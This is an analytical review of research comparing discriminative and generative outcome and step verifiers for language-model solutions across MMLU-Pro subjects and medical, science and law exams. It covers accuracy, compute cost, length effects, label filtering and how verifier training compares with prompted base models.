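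The generative outcome verifier beat the next best verifier by 2.0 to 5.0 points. The standard error of such a difference is about 1.5 points by the rough calculation used for ThinkPRM's physics test, and probably smaller. The ranking was also similar with the two other base models. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even though all five solvers answered the same questions.

The lead also held for solvers whose solutions were not in the verifiers' training data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated all the training solutions, and the other four solvers range from 3 to 70 billion parameters.

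Lee and colleagues call the generative step verifier "not competitive", which is too harsh for these results. Averaged over the five solvers, it scored 65.5%, compared with 65.6% for the discriminative outcome verifier and 65.4% for the discriminative step verifier. It came last with three solvers and second with two. A difference of half a point is also about as large as the variation in the same verifier's score within the paper. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama solver, the discriminative outcome verifier scores 64.93% in one set of results and 65.38% in another.

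The criticism fits better when the verifiers have fewer solutions to choose from. With two or four solutions per question, the generative step verifier came last for all five solvers, on average about 1.5 points behind the discriminative outcome verifier. This would happen if the generative verifier rejected many correct solutions. It might reject the only correct solution out of two, but a set of 16 often includes another correct one that it accepts.

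When the solver was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is five times the size of the verifiers' base model, the discriminative verifiers added only 0.1 and 0.6 points to its majority vote. The generative outcome verifier added 4.0 points and the generative step verifier 1.8. Written checks were thus more useful than scores for judging a solver stronger than the verifier, although they helped much less than they did with weaker solvers.

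No verifier came close to always choosing a correct solution when one was available. The 8-billion-parameter Llama solver reached the right answer at least once in 16 attempts for 85.9% of the questions, but the best verifier chose a right answer for only 70.0%. Some of the difference comes from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, which a good verifier might reject.

### How firm the ranking is within law, history or health

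Lee and colleagues plot the results for each subject and report that the generative outcome verifier did not fall notably behind in any of them. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim of significant gains in every subject, which is hard to establish with so few questions. Law has 145 test questions, history 150 and health 140. In law, a five-point lead is about seven questions, and the standard error of a difference can be as high as 5.9 points by the same calculation. The five training runs reduce the effect of luck in training, but not the uncertainty from having so few test questions.

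Discriminative and generative outcome verifiers use the same labels, so comparing them is more controlled than comparing step and outcome verifiers. The generative step verifier had noisier labels than the generative outcome verifier and trained on only about half as many chains. Lee and colleagues attribute its weakness to long solutions, automatic labels and the filtering of chains.

The training format may also have contributed. In training, the generative step verifier receives a flawed solution only up to its first wrong step, but in testing it receives the whole solution. Most flawed training solutions would therefore end before stating an answer, while correct ones run to the end. The verifier could learn to treat a missing answer as a sign of error, which wouldn't help in testing because those solutions are complete. ThinkPRM's recipe has the same mismatch. Lee and colleagues could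 test this explanation by training the verifier on complete solutions.

Poor tuning is a less likely cause. Changing the learning rate or the size of the LoRA correction raised the generative step verifier's accuracy with 16 solutions by at most 0.3 points, and the discriminative step verifier's by at most 0.5. But the discriminative step verifier follows VersaPRM's training method, and *ContextPRM* has since reported much larger gains outside mathematics, so the tie between discriminative step and outcome verifiers may not hold for the best current discriminative step verifiers.

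### Exams in science, medicine and law

Lee and colleagues also took the verifiers trained on MMLU-Pro and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, MedQA and LEXam, which draws its questions from 340 law exams. The solvers again wrote 16 solutions per question. The generative outcome verifier did best on GPQA-Diamond, as it had on MMLU-Pro.

On the medical and law exams, both generative verifiers did significantly better than both discriminative ones, although the generative step verifier had only matched the discriminative verifiers on MMLU-Pro. The generative outcome verifier beat the generative step verifier on solutions by SmolLM3-3B and was about equal to it on solutions by gemma-2-9b-it.

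That is the most encouraging evidence so far for written checks in medicine and law, but it comes from only two fairly small solvers. Lee and colleagues left out the other three because their answers were sometimes worse than random guesses. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct should do far better than chance on medical exam questions, so a fault in the prompts or in the program that extracted the answers seems a more likely cause than a lack of medical knowledge. If so, the test would be worth repeating with the fault fixed, since the strongest solver's mistakes are probably the hardest to spot.

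These exams also don't test transfer to a new subject, because the verifiers had trained on 7,806 solutions to law questions and 7,202 to health questions from MMLU-Pro. The exams show only that what the verifiers learned carries over to different questions in the same fields.

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, had none of these exams and reported only one training run for the fourteen subjects. In it, Lee and colleagues warned that their results might not extend to open-ended writing, because every task had a checkable answer. The warning still applies, though the 2026 revision omits it from its list of limitations. Judging a legal opinion is quite different from choosing the right option in a law exam, because several conclusions may be defensible and the quality of the argument matters in itself.

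### Training on one subject at a time

Lee and colleagues also measured how much each kind of verifier depends on the full training set. For each subject, they trained a verifier only on solutions to that subject's questions, tested it only on that subject, and compared it with a verifier of the same kind trained on all fourteen subjects. They used 16 solutions per question.

Both discriminative verifiers did much worse when they were trained on only one subject, and the outcome verifier declined slightly more than the step verifier. The generative verifiers did only slightly worse, and in some subjects they improved.

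This experiment covers many subjects but does not measure transfer between them. The verifier trained only on law and the verifier trained on all fourteen subjects were both trained on law, and they differ in whether training also included the other thirteen. To measure transfer, the team would have to train a verifier on only those thirteen subjects and then test it on law. A verifier that does very well in the single-subject experiment could still fail that test.

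Training on one subject also means training on far less data. The table below shows how much was available in a few subjects. The chain counts are approximate, calculated from the percentages that Lee and colleagues report keeping.

| Subject | Questions | Solutions | Chains for the outcome verifier | Chains for the step verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 500 | 7,806 | 16,100 | 7,100 |
| Health | 456 | 7,202 | 11,700 | 8,000 |
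| Physics | 500 | 6,680 | 20,600 | 9,100 |
| History | 81 | 1,275 | 1,400 | 1,300 |
| All fourteen | 5,750 | 84,098 | 171,780 | 94,156 |

The history-only discriminative verifier is trained on 1,275 solutions, about 1.5% of the full set. It may do badly because it has no examples from other subjects or because it has too few examples overall. Lee and colleagues could separate these explanations by training another verifier on 1,275 solutions drawn from all fourteen subjects.

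They conclude that generative verifiers need fewer examples, which is plausible. An outcome label shows a discriminative verifier only whether a solution is right, while a chain gives a generative verifier hundreds of words to imitate. The generative verifiers' base models could also already reason in writing, whereas a classifier head has to be trained for a new task. ThinkPRM's success with 1,000 chains also supports this conclusion.

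Their further claim, that this efficiency explains the results on MedQA and LEXam, is less convincing. Law and health had larger training sets than most other MMLU-Pro subjects, so the discriminative verifiers were not especially short of examples there. Another possibility is that medical and legal exams depend more on particular facts, and that writing a check helps a verifier recall them. The knowledge in QwQ's chains could also have helped. A discriminative verifier built from a model already trained on those chains would show how much of the advantage comes from QwQ's text and how much from writing a check when judging.

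### Why ThinkPRM's result does not conflict with this one

Khalifa and colleagues found that a generative step verifier beat a discriminative one outside mathematics. Lee and colleagues used almost the same recipe and the same 14-billion-parameter base model, but their generative step verifier had no clear advantage on MMLU-Pro. The two experiments differ in nearly every other respect.

| | Khalifa and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
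|---|---|---|
| Training subjects | mathematics | fourteen subjects, including mathematics |
| Source of step labels | people | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
| Test subjects | physics and code | the same fourteen subjects, plus science, medical and law exams |
| Competitors | discriminative step verifier | discriminative step verifier and both kinds of outcome verifier |
| Result for the generative step verifier | ahead in both subjects | about equal to the discriminative verifiers on MMLU-Pro, ahead in medicine and law, behind the generative outcome verifier overall |

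Khalifa and colleagues studied how a verifier trained on mathematics judges another subject, while Lee and colleagues studied which kind of verifier to build when training examples from the subject are available. A generative step verifier may cope better with an unfamiliar subject but lose that advantage once a discriminative verifier has been trained on thousands of examples from that subject.

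Lee and colleagues' results are therefore more relevant to a developer who has an answer key for medical questions. ThinkPRM's tests are closer to the situation of a developer with no medical examples, although they covered physics and code rather than medicine. They also did not compare ThinkPRM with a generative outcome verifier trained on mathematics, so this developer cannot learn from them how well one would perform.

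Lee and colleagues trained all four kinds of verifier on PRM800K but tested them only on mathematics. Testing the same verifiers on the MMLU-Pro solutions would have shown, with the base model held constant, which kind transfers best from mathematics to law.

Khalifa and colleagues used only the discriminative verifier's last step score, which may have inflated ThinkPRM's lead. On MMLU-Pro, Lee and colleagues' discriminative step verifier did 0.6 to 1.7 points worse, depending on the solver, with the last step score than with the lowest. If the effect was similar in physics, it accounts for only a small part of ThinkPRM's 8-point lead.

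### What a written check costs

Lee and colleagues measured the time each verifier took per solution on MMLU-Pro, with solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Verifier | Seconds per solution | Time for all 248,836 test solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, outcome or step | 0.0005 | 2 minutes |
| Generative step | 0.0306 | 2.1 hours |
| Generative outcome | 0.0571 | 3.9 hours |

The generative outcome verifier takes 114 times as long as a discriminative one, and the generative step verifier takes 61 times as long. The step verifier is the faster of the two because it stops at the first error it finds. If these times cover all ten chains, a single chain from the outcome verifier would take about eleven times as long as a discriminative score.

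Lee and colleagues recommend discriminative verifiers when time or computing power is limited, and the generative outcome verifier when reliability matters more, especially in medicine and law. But the accuracies behind this advice were measured with every verifier judging the same number of solutions. A system with a discriminative verifier could use the time it saves to generate more solutions.

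### Comparing verifiers at equal cost

Suppose a written check of one solution, including all its chains, takes *k* times as much compute as writing the solution, and a discriminative score takes almost none. The compute needed for 16 solutions with discriminative scores is then enough for only 16/(1 + *k*) solutions with written checks, which is 8 if *k* = 1 and 4 if *k* = 3.

Lee and colleagues' results for different numbers of solutions allow this comparison outside mathematics. The figures are again percentages of MMLU-Pro questions answered correctly.

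| Solver | Better discriminative verifier, 16 solutions | Generative outcome, 8 solutions (*k* = 1) | Generative outcome, 4 solutions (*k* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 61.13 | 62.14 | 56.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 68.02 | 68.59 | 66.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.93 | 67.57 | 63.76 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 61.93 | 62.78 | 60.20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.63 | 75.42 | 73.89 |

The generative outcome verifier wins with every solver when a check takes as much compute as a solution. When a check takes three times as much, the verifier loses with four solvers but still wins with the largest.

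The value of *k* depends mostly on the sizes of the two models, because the compute needed to write a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If each of the ten chains is as long as the solution, a 14-billion-parameter verifier uses 10 × 14/70 = 2 times as much compute as the 70-billion-parameter solver uses to write the solution. The compute budget then covers about five checked solutions, and four are enough to beat the discriminative verifiers. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama solver, *k* is 10 × 14/8 = 17.5, so the compute budget for 16 discriminatively scored solutions would not cover even one solution with a written check. Reasoning models often write checks longer than the solution, which would raise *k* further.

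With a small solver and a tight compute budget, generating more solutions and scoring them with a discriminative verifier works better than checking fewer with a generative one. A large budget may reverse this, because the discriminative verifiers gain less and less from additional solutions. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama solver, going from 8 to 16 solutions added 0.9 points for the discriminative outcome verifier and 2.4 for the generative one. At 16 solutions the generative verifier was 5 points ahead, and the discriminative verifier might never catch up, even with more solutions. Checking 16 solutions with the generative verifier would take as much compute as generating almost 300. The test set contains up to 128 solutions per question from this solver, enough to show whether the discriminative verifier's accuracy levels off.

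In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs in mathematics at a fixed computing budget. Discriminative scores combined with self-consistency (majority voting over the solver's answers) beat the best generative verification methods by up to 15.3% on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. This is the largest margin they report, and it comes from a small set. They also found that discriminative verifiers may do poorly without the vote. The MMLU-Pro estimates above use best-of-*N*, which ignores the vote, so they may understate how well the discriminative verifiers can perform.

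A generative verifier can also use compute more sensibly than by writing ten chains for every solution. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) derives a rule for dividing compute between solutions and checks. The number of solutions and the number of checks per solution should each grow as a power of total compute, and the exponent for solutions should be 1.5 to 2 times the exponent for checks. If checking uses most of the compute and the ratio is 2, a system with eight times as much compute should write four times as many solutions and check each one twice as many times. By this rule, a system with only a few solutions per question should write fewer checks of each than a system with many.

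Lee and colleagues used ten chains whether they had 2 solutions or 16, so their generative verifiers were probably less efficient than necessary when there were few solutions. Cutting ten chains to two would reduce *k* from 17.5 to 3.5 for the 8-billion-parameter solver, but it would also make the scores noisier. Measuring how accuracy on MedQA and LEXam changes with the number of chains would show whether written checks can use little enough compute for routine use in those subjects. The compute hardly matters for a single legal question, since checking 16 solutions takes about a second at the measured speed. It matters much more when training a solver by reinforcement learning, where a verifier may have to judge millions of solutions.

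## Why step-by-step verdicts fail on long solutions

On MMLU-Pro, Lee and colleagues' generative step verifier was 2 to 6 points behind their generative outcome verifier, although both had the same base model and judged the same solutions. They attribute the gap mainly to solution length. A verifier that judges every step has more chances to make a mistake in a long solution, and their method of selecting training examples left the step verifier few long solutions to learn from.

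### How small errors add up

Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 3% of correct steps, independently at each step. A fully correct solution with *T* steps passes only if every step passes, which has probability 0.97ᵀ. That is 86% for 5 steps, 54% for 20 and 22% for 50. An outcome verifier gives one verdict per solution, so 97% of correct solutions would pass at any length if it wrongly rejected a constant 3% of them, though that rate may also rise with length.

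Assuming that a verifier's errors are independent across steps is pessimistic. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, includes a trained verifier that accepted 94.3% of the correct steps in solutions with planted errors. If it rejected 5.7% of correct steps at random in all solutions, it would raise a false alarm in about a quarter of flawless five-step solutions. It did so in only 2.1% of 6,500 flawless solutions. Its false alarms seem to cluster in solutions that contain an error, where they cannot make the overall verdict wrong.

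Accumulated errors matter less when a verifier ranks solutions than when it accepts or rejects them. If all sixteen solutions to a question have about twenty steps, their scores all fall by roughly the same amount. The errors hurt the ranking when a long correct solution competes with a short wrong one, because the long solution's score falls more.

### The length theorems

Lee and colleagues turn this intuition into theorems. Let *u*ₜ be the true probability that step *t* is correct, given that all earlier steps are, and let *û*ₜ be the verifier's estimate. The probability that the whole solution is correct is the product of the *u*ₜ, and the theorems take the verifier's score to be the product of its estimates. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the log-error of the score is

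Δ = Σ δₜ, where δₜ = log *û*ₜ − log *u*ₜ, summed over *t* = 1, …, *T*.

For the discriminative step verifier, they prove that

E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2*k*ρ)*T*.

The expected squared log-error thus grows at least linearly with the number of steps. Here σ², which must be larger than 2*k*ρ, is a lower limit on the average variance of the step errors. The term 2*k*ρ accounts for errors that partly cancel. Errors more than *k* steps apart are uncorrelated, and the covariance of closer ones is never below −ρ. For a generative step verifier, sampling the verification chain adds variance τ² per step, so the bound becomes (σ² + τ² − 2*k*ρ)*T*.

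For an outcome verifier with log-error ε, the corresponding result is an upper bound,

E[ε²] ≤ *v* + *b*²,

where *v* limits the variance of the error and *b*² is the average square of its systematic part. Neither is supposed to depend on *T*.

With the invented values σ² = 0.01, *k* = 2 and ρ = 0.001, the step verifier's squared log-error is at least 0.03 for a 5-step solution and 0.3 for a 50-step solution. Its score would typically be off by a factor of about 1.2 for 5 steps and 1.7 for 50.

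The contrast between the two kinds of verifier comes largely from the assumptions. Lee and colleagues assume that *v* does not grow with length, but none of their stated conditions prevents *b*² from growing. An outcome verifier that becomes unreliable on a hundred-step argument would violate the bound. The variance floor for step verifiers is also less natural than it looks, because a trained discriminative verifier always gives the same solution the same score, so its variance can only come from differences between training runs.

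The proofs also assume that if the final step is correct, all earlier steps are correct too. This excludes solutions that recover from a mistake, which are the ones Lee and colleagues use to motivate the theorems.

The theorems describe scores that the main experiments did not use. The discriminative step verifier scored a solution by its lowest step score, which cannot keep shrinking the way a product does, and the generative one gave a single "Yes" probability after its chain. When Lee and colleagues tried the product for the discriminative verifier, with 16 solutions per question, accuracy stayed within half a point of accuracy with the minimum. Multiplying many step scores therefore does little harm at the lengths common in MMLU-Pro.

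A fourth theorem concerns averaging the scores of several chains. If the logarithms of the single-chain scores are right on average, the averaged score is too high, and the error grows with the length of the solution. This would make the verifier too lenient, whereas Lee and colleagues argue that it is too strict.

### Length and accuracy on MMLU-Pro

The measurements are better evidence than the theorems. Lee and colleagues sorted solutions into eight groups by length, from 1–2 steps up to 14–162, and measured how well each verifier judged the final answers. Both step verifiers fell considerably behind the outcome verifiers as solutions grew longer. Longer solutions tend to belong to harder questions, but this applies equally to all four verifiers.

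For each verifier, they also correlated the gain over majority voting in each subject with the average number of steps in that subject's solutions. The ranges below are approximate and are based on treating the fourteen subjects as independent observations.

| Verifier | Correlation of gain with length | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative outcome | +0.316 | −0.26 to +0.73 |
| Discriminative step | −0.058 | −0.57 to +0.49 |
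| Generative outcome | +0.399 | −0.17 to +0.77 |
| Generative step | −0.608 | −0.86 to −0.11 |

Only the generative step verifier's correlation is clearly different from zero. The outcome verifiers may do better in subjects with long solutions, but fourteen subjects are too few to confirm this.

The theory does not easily explain the results for the discriminative step verifier, which also judges every step. Its gains hardly vary with length, and its decline in the first test may come from the fixed threshold of 0.5. The lowest of thirty scores is more likely to fall below 0.5 than the lowest of three, even if the verifier still ranks the solutions to each question well. So the accumulation of errors may explain why step verifiers reject long solutions, but something else probably makes the generative verifier worse at choosing between them.

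### Solutions that recover from a mistake

A solver may write a wrong step, notice the mistake and still reach the right answer. Lee and colleagues looked for such solutions in ProcessBench by selecting those with at least one wrong step and a correct final answer. These make up 15.3% of the benchmark, or about 520 solutions, and both step verifiers did particularly badly on them.

The way step verifiers are trained should make them miss corrections that come later in a solution. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* states the usual assumption that once a solution contains an error, every continuation of it also counts as erroneous. Discriminative verifiers trained on this assumption receive no labels after the first error. If a solution's step scores are 0.97, 0.95, 0.05, 0.93 and 0.96, the minimum is 0.05, even if the fourth step retracts the third. The generative verifier learns from chains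 that stop at the first wrong step, so it usually reaches its verdict without examining any later correction.

Whether rejection is a mistake depends on what the verifier is for. The selection rule also admits solutions in which the error was harmless, two errors cancelled out, or the solver guessed well. Even a visible correction may be fake. *FoE* (2026) examined how reasoning models handle their own errors and classified 67.1% of the cases in the models' first solutions as true corrections and 32.4% as fake ones. Someone who only wants the right answer should accept a solution that reaches it despite a fake correction, but someone who needs a sound legal argument should not.

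With the larger of two base models, the outcome verifiers accepted more of these solutions and the step verifiers accepted fewer. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger step verifiers follow the assumption built into their training more closely. A simpler explanation is that they are better at finding the wrong step that these solutions do contain.

Every solution in this test has a correct answer, so a verifier that accepted everything would get a perfect score. The outcome verifiers might also have memorised the answers to well-known problems. To test for memorisation, Lee and colleagues made "shuffled" solutions by keeping each solution's last step and replacing all the earlier ones with steps from other solutions. The outcome verifiers' scores dropped sharply, more so with the larger base model, so the verifiers do use the intermediate steps.

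The control doesn't show that the verifiers recognise when an error has been corrected, since they could reject the altered solutions because the steps are unrelated to the question. A closer test would keep the original error and delete only the passage that corrects it.

### Verifiers that allow for repairs

Several newer methods drop the assumption that an error is permanent. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, but as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach.

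*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, in which Monte Carlo estimation can label a wrong step as correct when a later step repairs it. The method uses a language model to find such corrections and judge whether the step itself was right.

*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) adds a score for the overall strategy to the step scores. This score is the average correctness of several attempts at the problem by a solver following the same high-level approach.

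*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* puts recovery into the formula for the score. For each step, a discriminative verifier predicts a break probability αₜ, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability βₜ, that it resolves an earlier error. The probability that the reasoning is valid after step *t* is

*p*ₜ = *p*ₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − *p*ₜ₋₁)βₜ, starting from *p*₀ = 1.

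Suppose ordinary steps have α = 0.02 and β = 0.05, but the third step has α = 0.90 and the fourth has β = 0.85. The scores after each of the five steps are then 0.98, 0.96, 0.10, 0.86 and 0.85. The score drops at the error and recovers at the correction, so a system that used the final score would keep this solution.

The formula also reduces how much accumulated errors lower the score. With a break probability of 3% at every step and no repairs, the score after 50 steps is 0.22, as in the first example. Adding a repair probability of 5% at every step raises it to 0.63.

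PRM800K has no labels after the first error, so it offers very few examples of repair. The method addresses this by adding three solutions with only outcome labels for every solution with step labels. If a solution contains a likely error but reaches the correct answer, training can raise the repair probability of a later step. The method improved beam search by 5.6% on average compared with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

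Its training data are mathematical, as are the benchmarks for noise-aware learning and the solutions that *Beyond the First Error* set out to label. It is therefore still an open question whether a verifier can learn from mathematics to recognise a repair in a medical or legal argument. *SCI-PRM* (2026) could offer a way to test this in science, because it scores each step of a scientific solution together with any tool calls and their outputs, and a tool's output often exposes an earlier mistake.

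### How filtering removes long solutions

Errors also accumulate when the training data is built. A chain enters the generative step verifier's training set only if QwQ, the larger model that writes the example checks, matches the label on every step up to the first error. If QwQ matches each label independently with 95% probability, 77% of chains for flawless five-step solutions are kept, but only 36% of chains for flawless twenty-step solutions. The outcome verifier's chains need to match only one label, regardless of the solution's length.

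Lee and colleagues measured the effect with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps by which solution lengths in one set must change to match those in another. If one set has solutions of 2, 4 and 6 steps and another has solutions of 2, 4 and 12, the distance is 2. The distance between MMLU-Pro's training and test solutions was 0.202 before filtering. After filtering, it rose to 0.532 for the generative outcome verifier's training set and 3.083 for the generative step verifier's.

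| Subject | Chains kept, outcome (%) | Chains kept, step (%) | Distance, outcome | Distance, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 37.0 | 13.5 | 3.61 | 12.74 |
| Chemistry | 71.9 | 30.1 | 1.13 | 6.92 |
| Physics | 77.0 | 34.2 | 1.20 | 5.95 |
| Mathematics | 70.3 | 30.8 | 0.28 | 4.66 |
| Law | 51.6 | 22.7 | 0.09 | 1.28 |
| Health | 40.5 | 27.7 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| History | 28.4 | 26.0 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

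The shift is largest in subjects that involve calculation and small in law, health and history. If this shift is what weakens the generative step verifier, the effect should be strongest in subjects close to mathematics, which is the reverse of the usual pattern when verifiers are used outside mathematics. That would also help explain why this verifier did relatively well on the medical and law exams.

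Across the fourteen subjects, the distance correlates at −0.625 with the generative step verifier's gain over majority voting, and only weakly with the other verifiers' gains. But solution length itself has almost the same correlation with the generative step verifier's gain. Subjects with long solutions probably lose the most long chains, so we can't tell from these data whether the missing training examples or the long test solutions reduce the gain.

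Some disagreements between QwQ and the labels have little to do with knowledge of the subject. Under Zeng and colleagues' labelling instructions, which Lee and colleagues reprint, a step is bad if it is hard to verify, is off-topic or leads to a dead end. QwQ had to judge only whether each step was correct. Llama, which produced the labels, also had access to the right answer, while QwQ did not. A long technical solution has many steps that are true but hard to verify, and any one of them could cause the filter to discard a good check.

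Lee and colleagues tried two fixes. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash relabel the steps, which changed about 60% of the labels, partly because of a parsing problem. They also tried a looser filter, which kept a chain for a wrong solution if it rejected any step but still required a chain for a correct solution to accept every step. The accuracies are for 16 solutions per question from the 8-billion-parameter Llama solver.

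| Training data for the generative step verifier | Chains kept (%) | Distance | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0 | 3.08 | 64.26 |
| New labels | 44.0 | 3.27 | 64.84 |
| Looser filter | 45.5 | 2.00 | 64.82 |

The generative outcome verifier reached 70.02% in the same comparison. The looser filter removed about two fifths of the excess length shift relative to the outcome verifier's data, but closed only a tenth of the accuracy gap. If the length shift were the main cause, accuracy should have improved more. The remaining long solutions may matter most, but this experiment gives more reason to doubt the explanation than Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

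### Noisy labels

Lee and colleagues also name label noise as a cause. To test this, they flipped some of PRM800K's human step labels, varying the share of solutions affected and the probability of flipping each label within them. They then trained step verifiers on the noisy labels and tested them on the grade-school part of ProcessBench. The discriminative step verifier was highly sensitive to the noise, while the generative one was fairly robust.

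They suggest that random errors can slightly reduce overfitting. Consensus filtering is a more direct explanation, if they applied it after adding the noise. When someone flips the label of an obviously correct step, QwQ's verdict usually won't match the new label, so the filter keeps the chain out of the training data. The generative verifier then has one fewer training example, while the discriminative verifier trains on the wrong label.

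Better labels should therefore help the discriminative verifier more. On MMLU-Pro, with 16 solutions per question, Gemini's labels raised the discriminative verifier's accuracy by 1.0 point and the generative step verifier's by 0.6. Both gains are small, and with two or four solutions per question both verifiers did slightly worse.

Random noise is also less harmful than the mistakes a language model makes. Llama and QwQ may misjudge the same step for the same reason, and the filter would then keep the bad label. The experiment therefore shows that the generative step verifier can tolerate random errors in easy arithmetic, but not how well it tolerates systematic errors in chemistry or law. Even so, it doesn't support the claim in Lee and colleagues' abstract that label noise explains this verifier's weakness.

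### Why step labels helped ThinkPRM

Khalifa and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since filtering ThinkPRM's training chains by step labels produced a better verifier than filtering them by outcome.

However, both verifiers in that experiment judged each step, including the one trained on outcome-filtered chains, where the filter checked only the last verdict. Lee and colleagues' generative outcome verifier, by contrast, gives a single verdict. Khalifa and colleagues showed that a verifier that must judge steps should learn from correct step verdicts, but they did not test whether a verifier should judge steps at all.

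The outcome filter is especially harmful for this kind of verifier. Suppose the first error in a wrong solution is at step 6, but the check rejects step 2 and stops there. Its last verdict is "incorrect" and the answer is wrong, so the filter keeps the chain. A verifier trained on many such chains learns to reject correct steps.

This fault hurt the verifier's results in the test, which used it to guide beam search on 100 MATH problems. In beam search, rejecting a sound second step can discard a solution that would have succeeded. When a verifier ranks finished solutions, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments, rejecting a wrong solution at the wrong step does no harm.

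The difference between human and automatic labels can't fully explain the results. In mathematics, Lee and colleagues used the same human labels, and the generative outcome verifier was still slightly better than the step verifier at choosing finished solutions. The results are compatible if step verdicts mainly help guide unfinished solutions. Comparing both kinds of verifier in beam search, with the same base model and human labels, would test this.

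### How much is due to the subject

A lack of subject knowledge can't easily explain the step verifier's deficit on MMLU-Pro, because the generative outcome verifier has the same base model and handles the same subjects well. Most of the roughly 6-point gap between the two verifiers with the Llama solver must come from differences in how they learn and reach a verdict.

One of these differences is what the verifiers were trained to predict. The outcome verifier learned to predict whether the final answer is right, which is also what MMLU-Pro measures. The step verifier learned a stricter standard, under which one bad step makes a solution unacceptable even if the answer is right. In mathematics, where Lee and colleagues trained both verifiers to accept a solution only if every step was correct, the gap between them was small. Part of the step verifier's deficit may therefore come from applying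 a different standard.

Looking for a faulty step can help even where a verdict on every step does not. Khalifa and colleagues tried three instructions on language models without verification training. On one olympiad-level part of ProcessBench, QwQ-32B-Preview scored an F1 of 50.6% when it gave a single yes or no, 40.1% when it labelled each step, and 65.4% when it named the first bad step and then gave a yes or no. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B also did best with the last instruction, at 77.7%, but labelling every step did not lower its score.

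Some tasks may be inherently unsuited to step verdicts. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), models judged their own work in mathematics, code, science and instruction following, and step-by-step judging did very badly on instruction following. If the instruction sets a word limit, every step of a plan to meet it can look fine while the finished text is too long. But a model trained to use tools over many turns judged steps on instruction following much better than models trained on other single domains, so training mattered too.

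The two repairs that Lee and colleagues tried recovered only about half a point each, so the largest cause within training remains unidentified. They could test one candidate, the missing solutions, by training the generative outcome verifier only on solutions for which the step verifier also has chains. If that verifier's accuracy fell to about 64%, the missing solutions would be the cause. If it stayed near 70%, the cause would be the step verdicts, the stricter target, or stopping at the first error.

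## What verification training adds to the base model

Much of what a language model learns from verification training is how to carry a check through to a usable verdict, which should help it in any subject. It is less clear whether the training also improves the model's judgement in subjects outside the training. Two of the main transfer studies, on ThinkPRM and on mathematics-trained verifiers for code, do not include the comparison that would show this. When researchers have made this comparison for step verifiers, the gains came mostly on questions that contain all the information the verifier needs.

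### The comparison that isolates transfer

To isolate transfer, researchers can compare a trained verifier with its own prompted base model on the same solutions, in a subject left out of training. The difference between their scores is what the training added in that subject.

The difference in accuracy between the prompted and trained models can still be misleading. Suppose the prompted model judges 60% of a set of legal solutions correctly, and 68% after training on mathematics. If the prompted model gave no verdict on 12% of the solutions, it was right on 60/88, or 68%, of the rest. Training would then have taught it to finish its checks without making it better at telling good legal reasoning from bad.

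A rough correction follows from this example. If a share *u* of the outputs has no usable verdict and is counted as wrong, dividing the score *S* by (1 − *u*) gives the score on the remaining solutions. The change in this corrected score after training estimates the gain in judgement, and the rest of the gain in *S* is procedural.

### Where prompted judges go wrong

Khalifa and colleagues found that changing a few words of the instruction could move a prompted judge's F1 by 3 to 4 points. Many outputs also contained no usable verdict, because the model got stuck in a loop, solved the problem from scratch or used the wrong format. When R1-Distill-Qwen-14B judged correctly, its reasoning chains were usually shorter than 3,000 tokens. Its incorrect chains varied more in length, with a sharp peak between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens.

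One of this model's failures came from never giving a verdict and had little to do with judgement. The model was checking a solution about an infinite continued fraction whose value is √2. It correctly identified that the sixth step multiplied out an equation wrongly, and concluded that the solution was flawed from there on. It then estimated the fraction numerically as 2.414, found that this conflicted with its own derivation of √2, and began solving the problem repeatedly.

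In another case, the model's judgement was at fault. While checking a geometry solution, it wrote that a symmetry argument was not fully explained and that the reasoning felt rushed. It then assumed the answer was right and accepted the solution "with some reservations". Training a model to finish its checks would fix the earlier failure but not this one.

### ThinkPRM against its untrained base models

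After fine-tuning on 1,000 verification chains, all four base models scored higher on OlympiadBench and OmniMath, the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. The table gives F1 scores, with the share of unusable outputs in brackets.

| Base model | OlympiadBench, prompted | OlympiadBench, trained | OmniMath, prompted | OmniMath, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 (51.4%) | 76.3 (1.4%) | 5.4 (55.1%) | 75.7 (2.4%) |
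| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 (18.2%) | 73.4 (1.1%) | 45.7 (20.9%) | 74.0 (1.4%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 (13.3%) | 87.3 (2.3%) | 67.8 (18.6%) | 85.7 (2.3%) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 (7.9%) | 73.1 (15.1%) | 55.5 (10.9%) | 73.2 (7.9%) |

The smallest model gained more than 70 points on both parts. Applying the correction to all the scores gives an estimate of how much of each gain came from judgement.

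| Base model | OlympiadBench gain | Corrected gain | OmniMath gain | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 71.3 | 67.1 | 70.3 | 65.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28.6 | 19.4 | 28.3 | 17.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14.5 | 5.4 | 17.9 | 4.4 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 22.5 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 17.2 |

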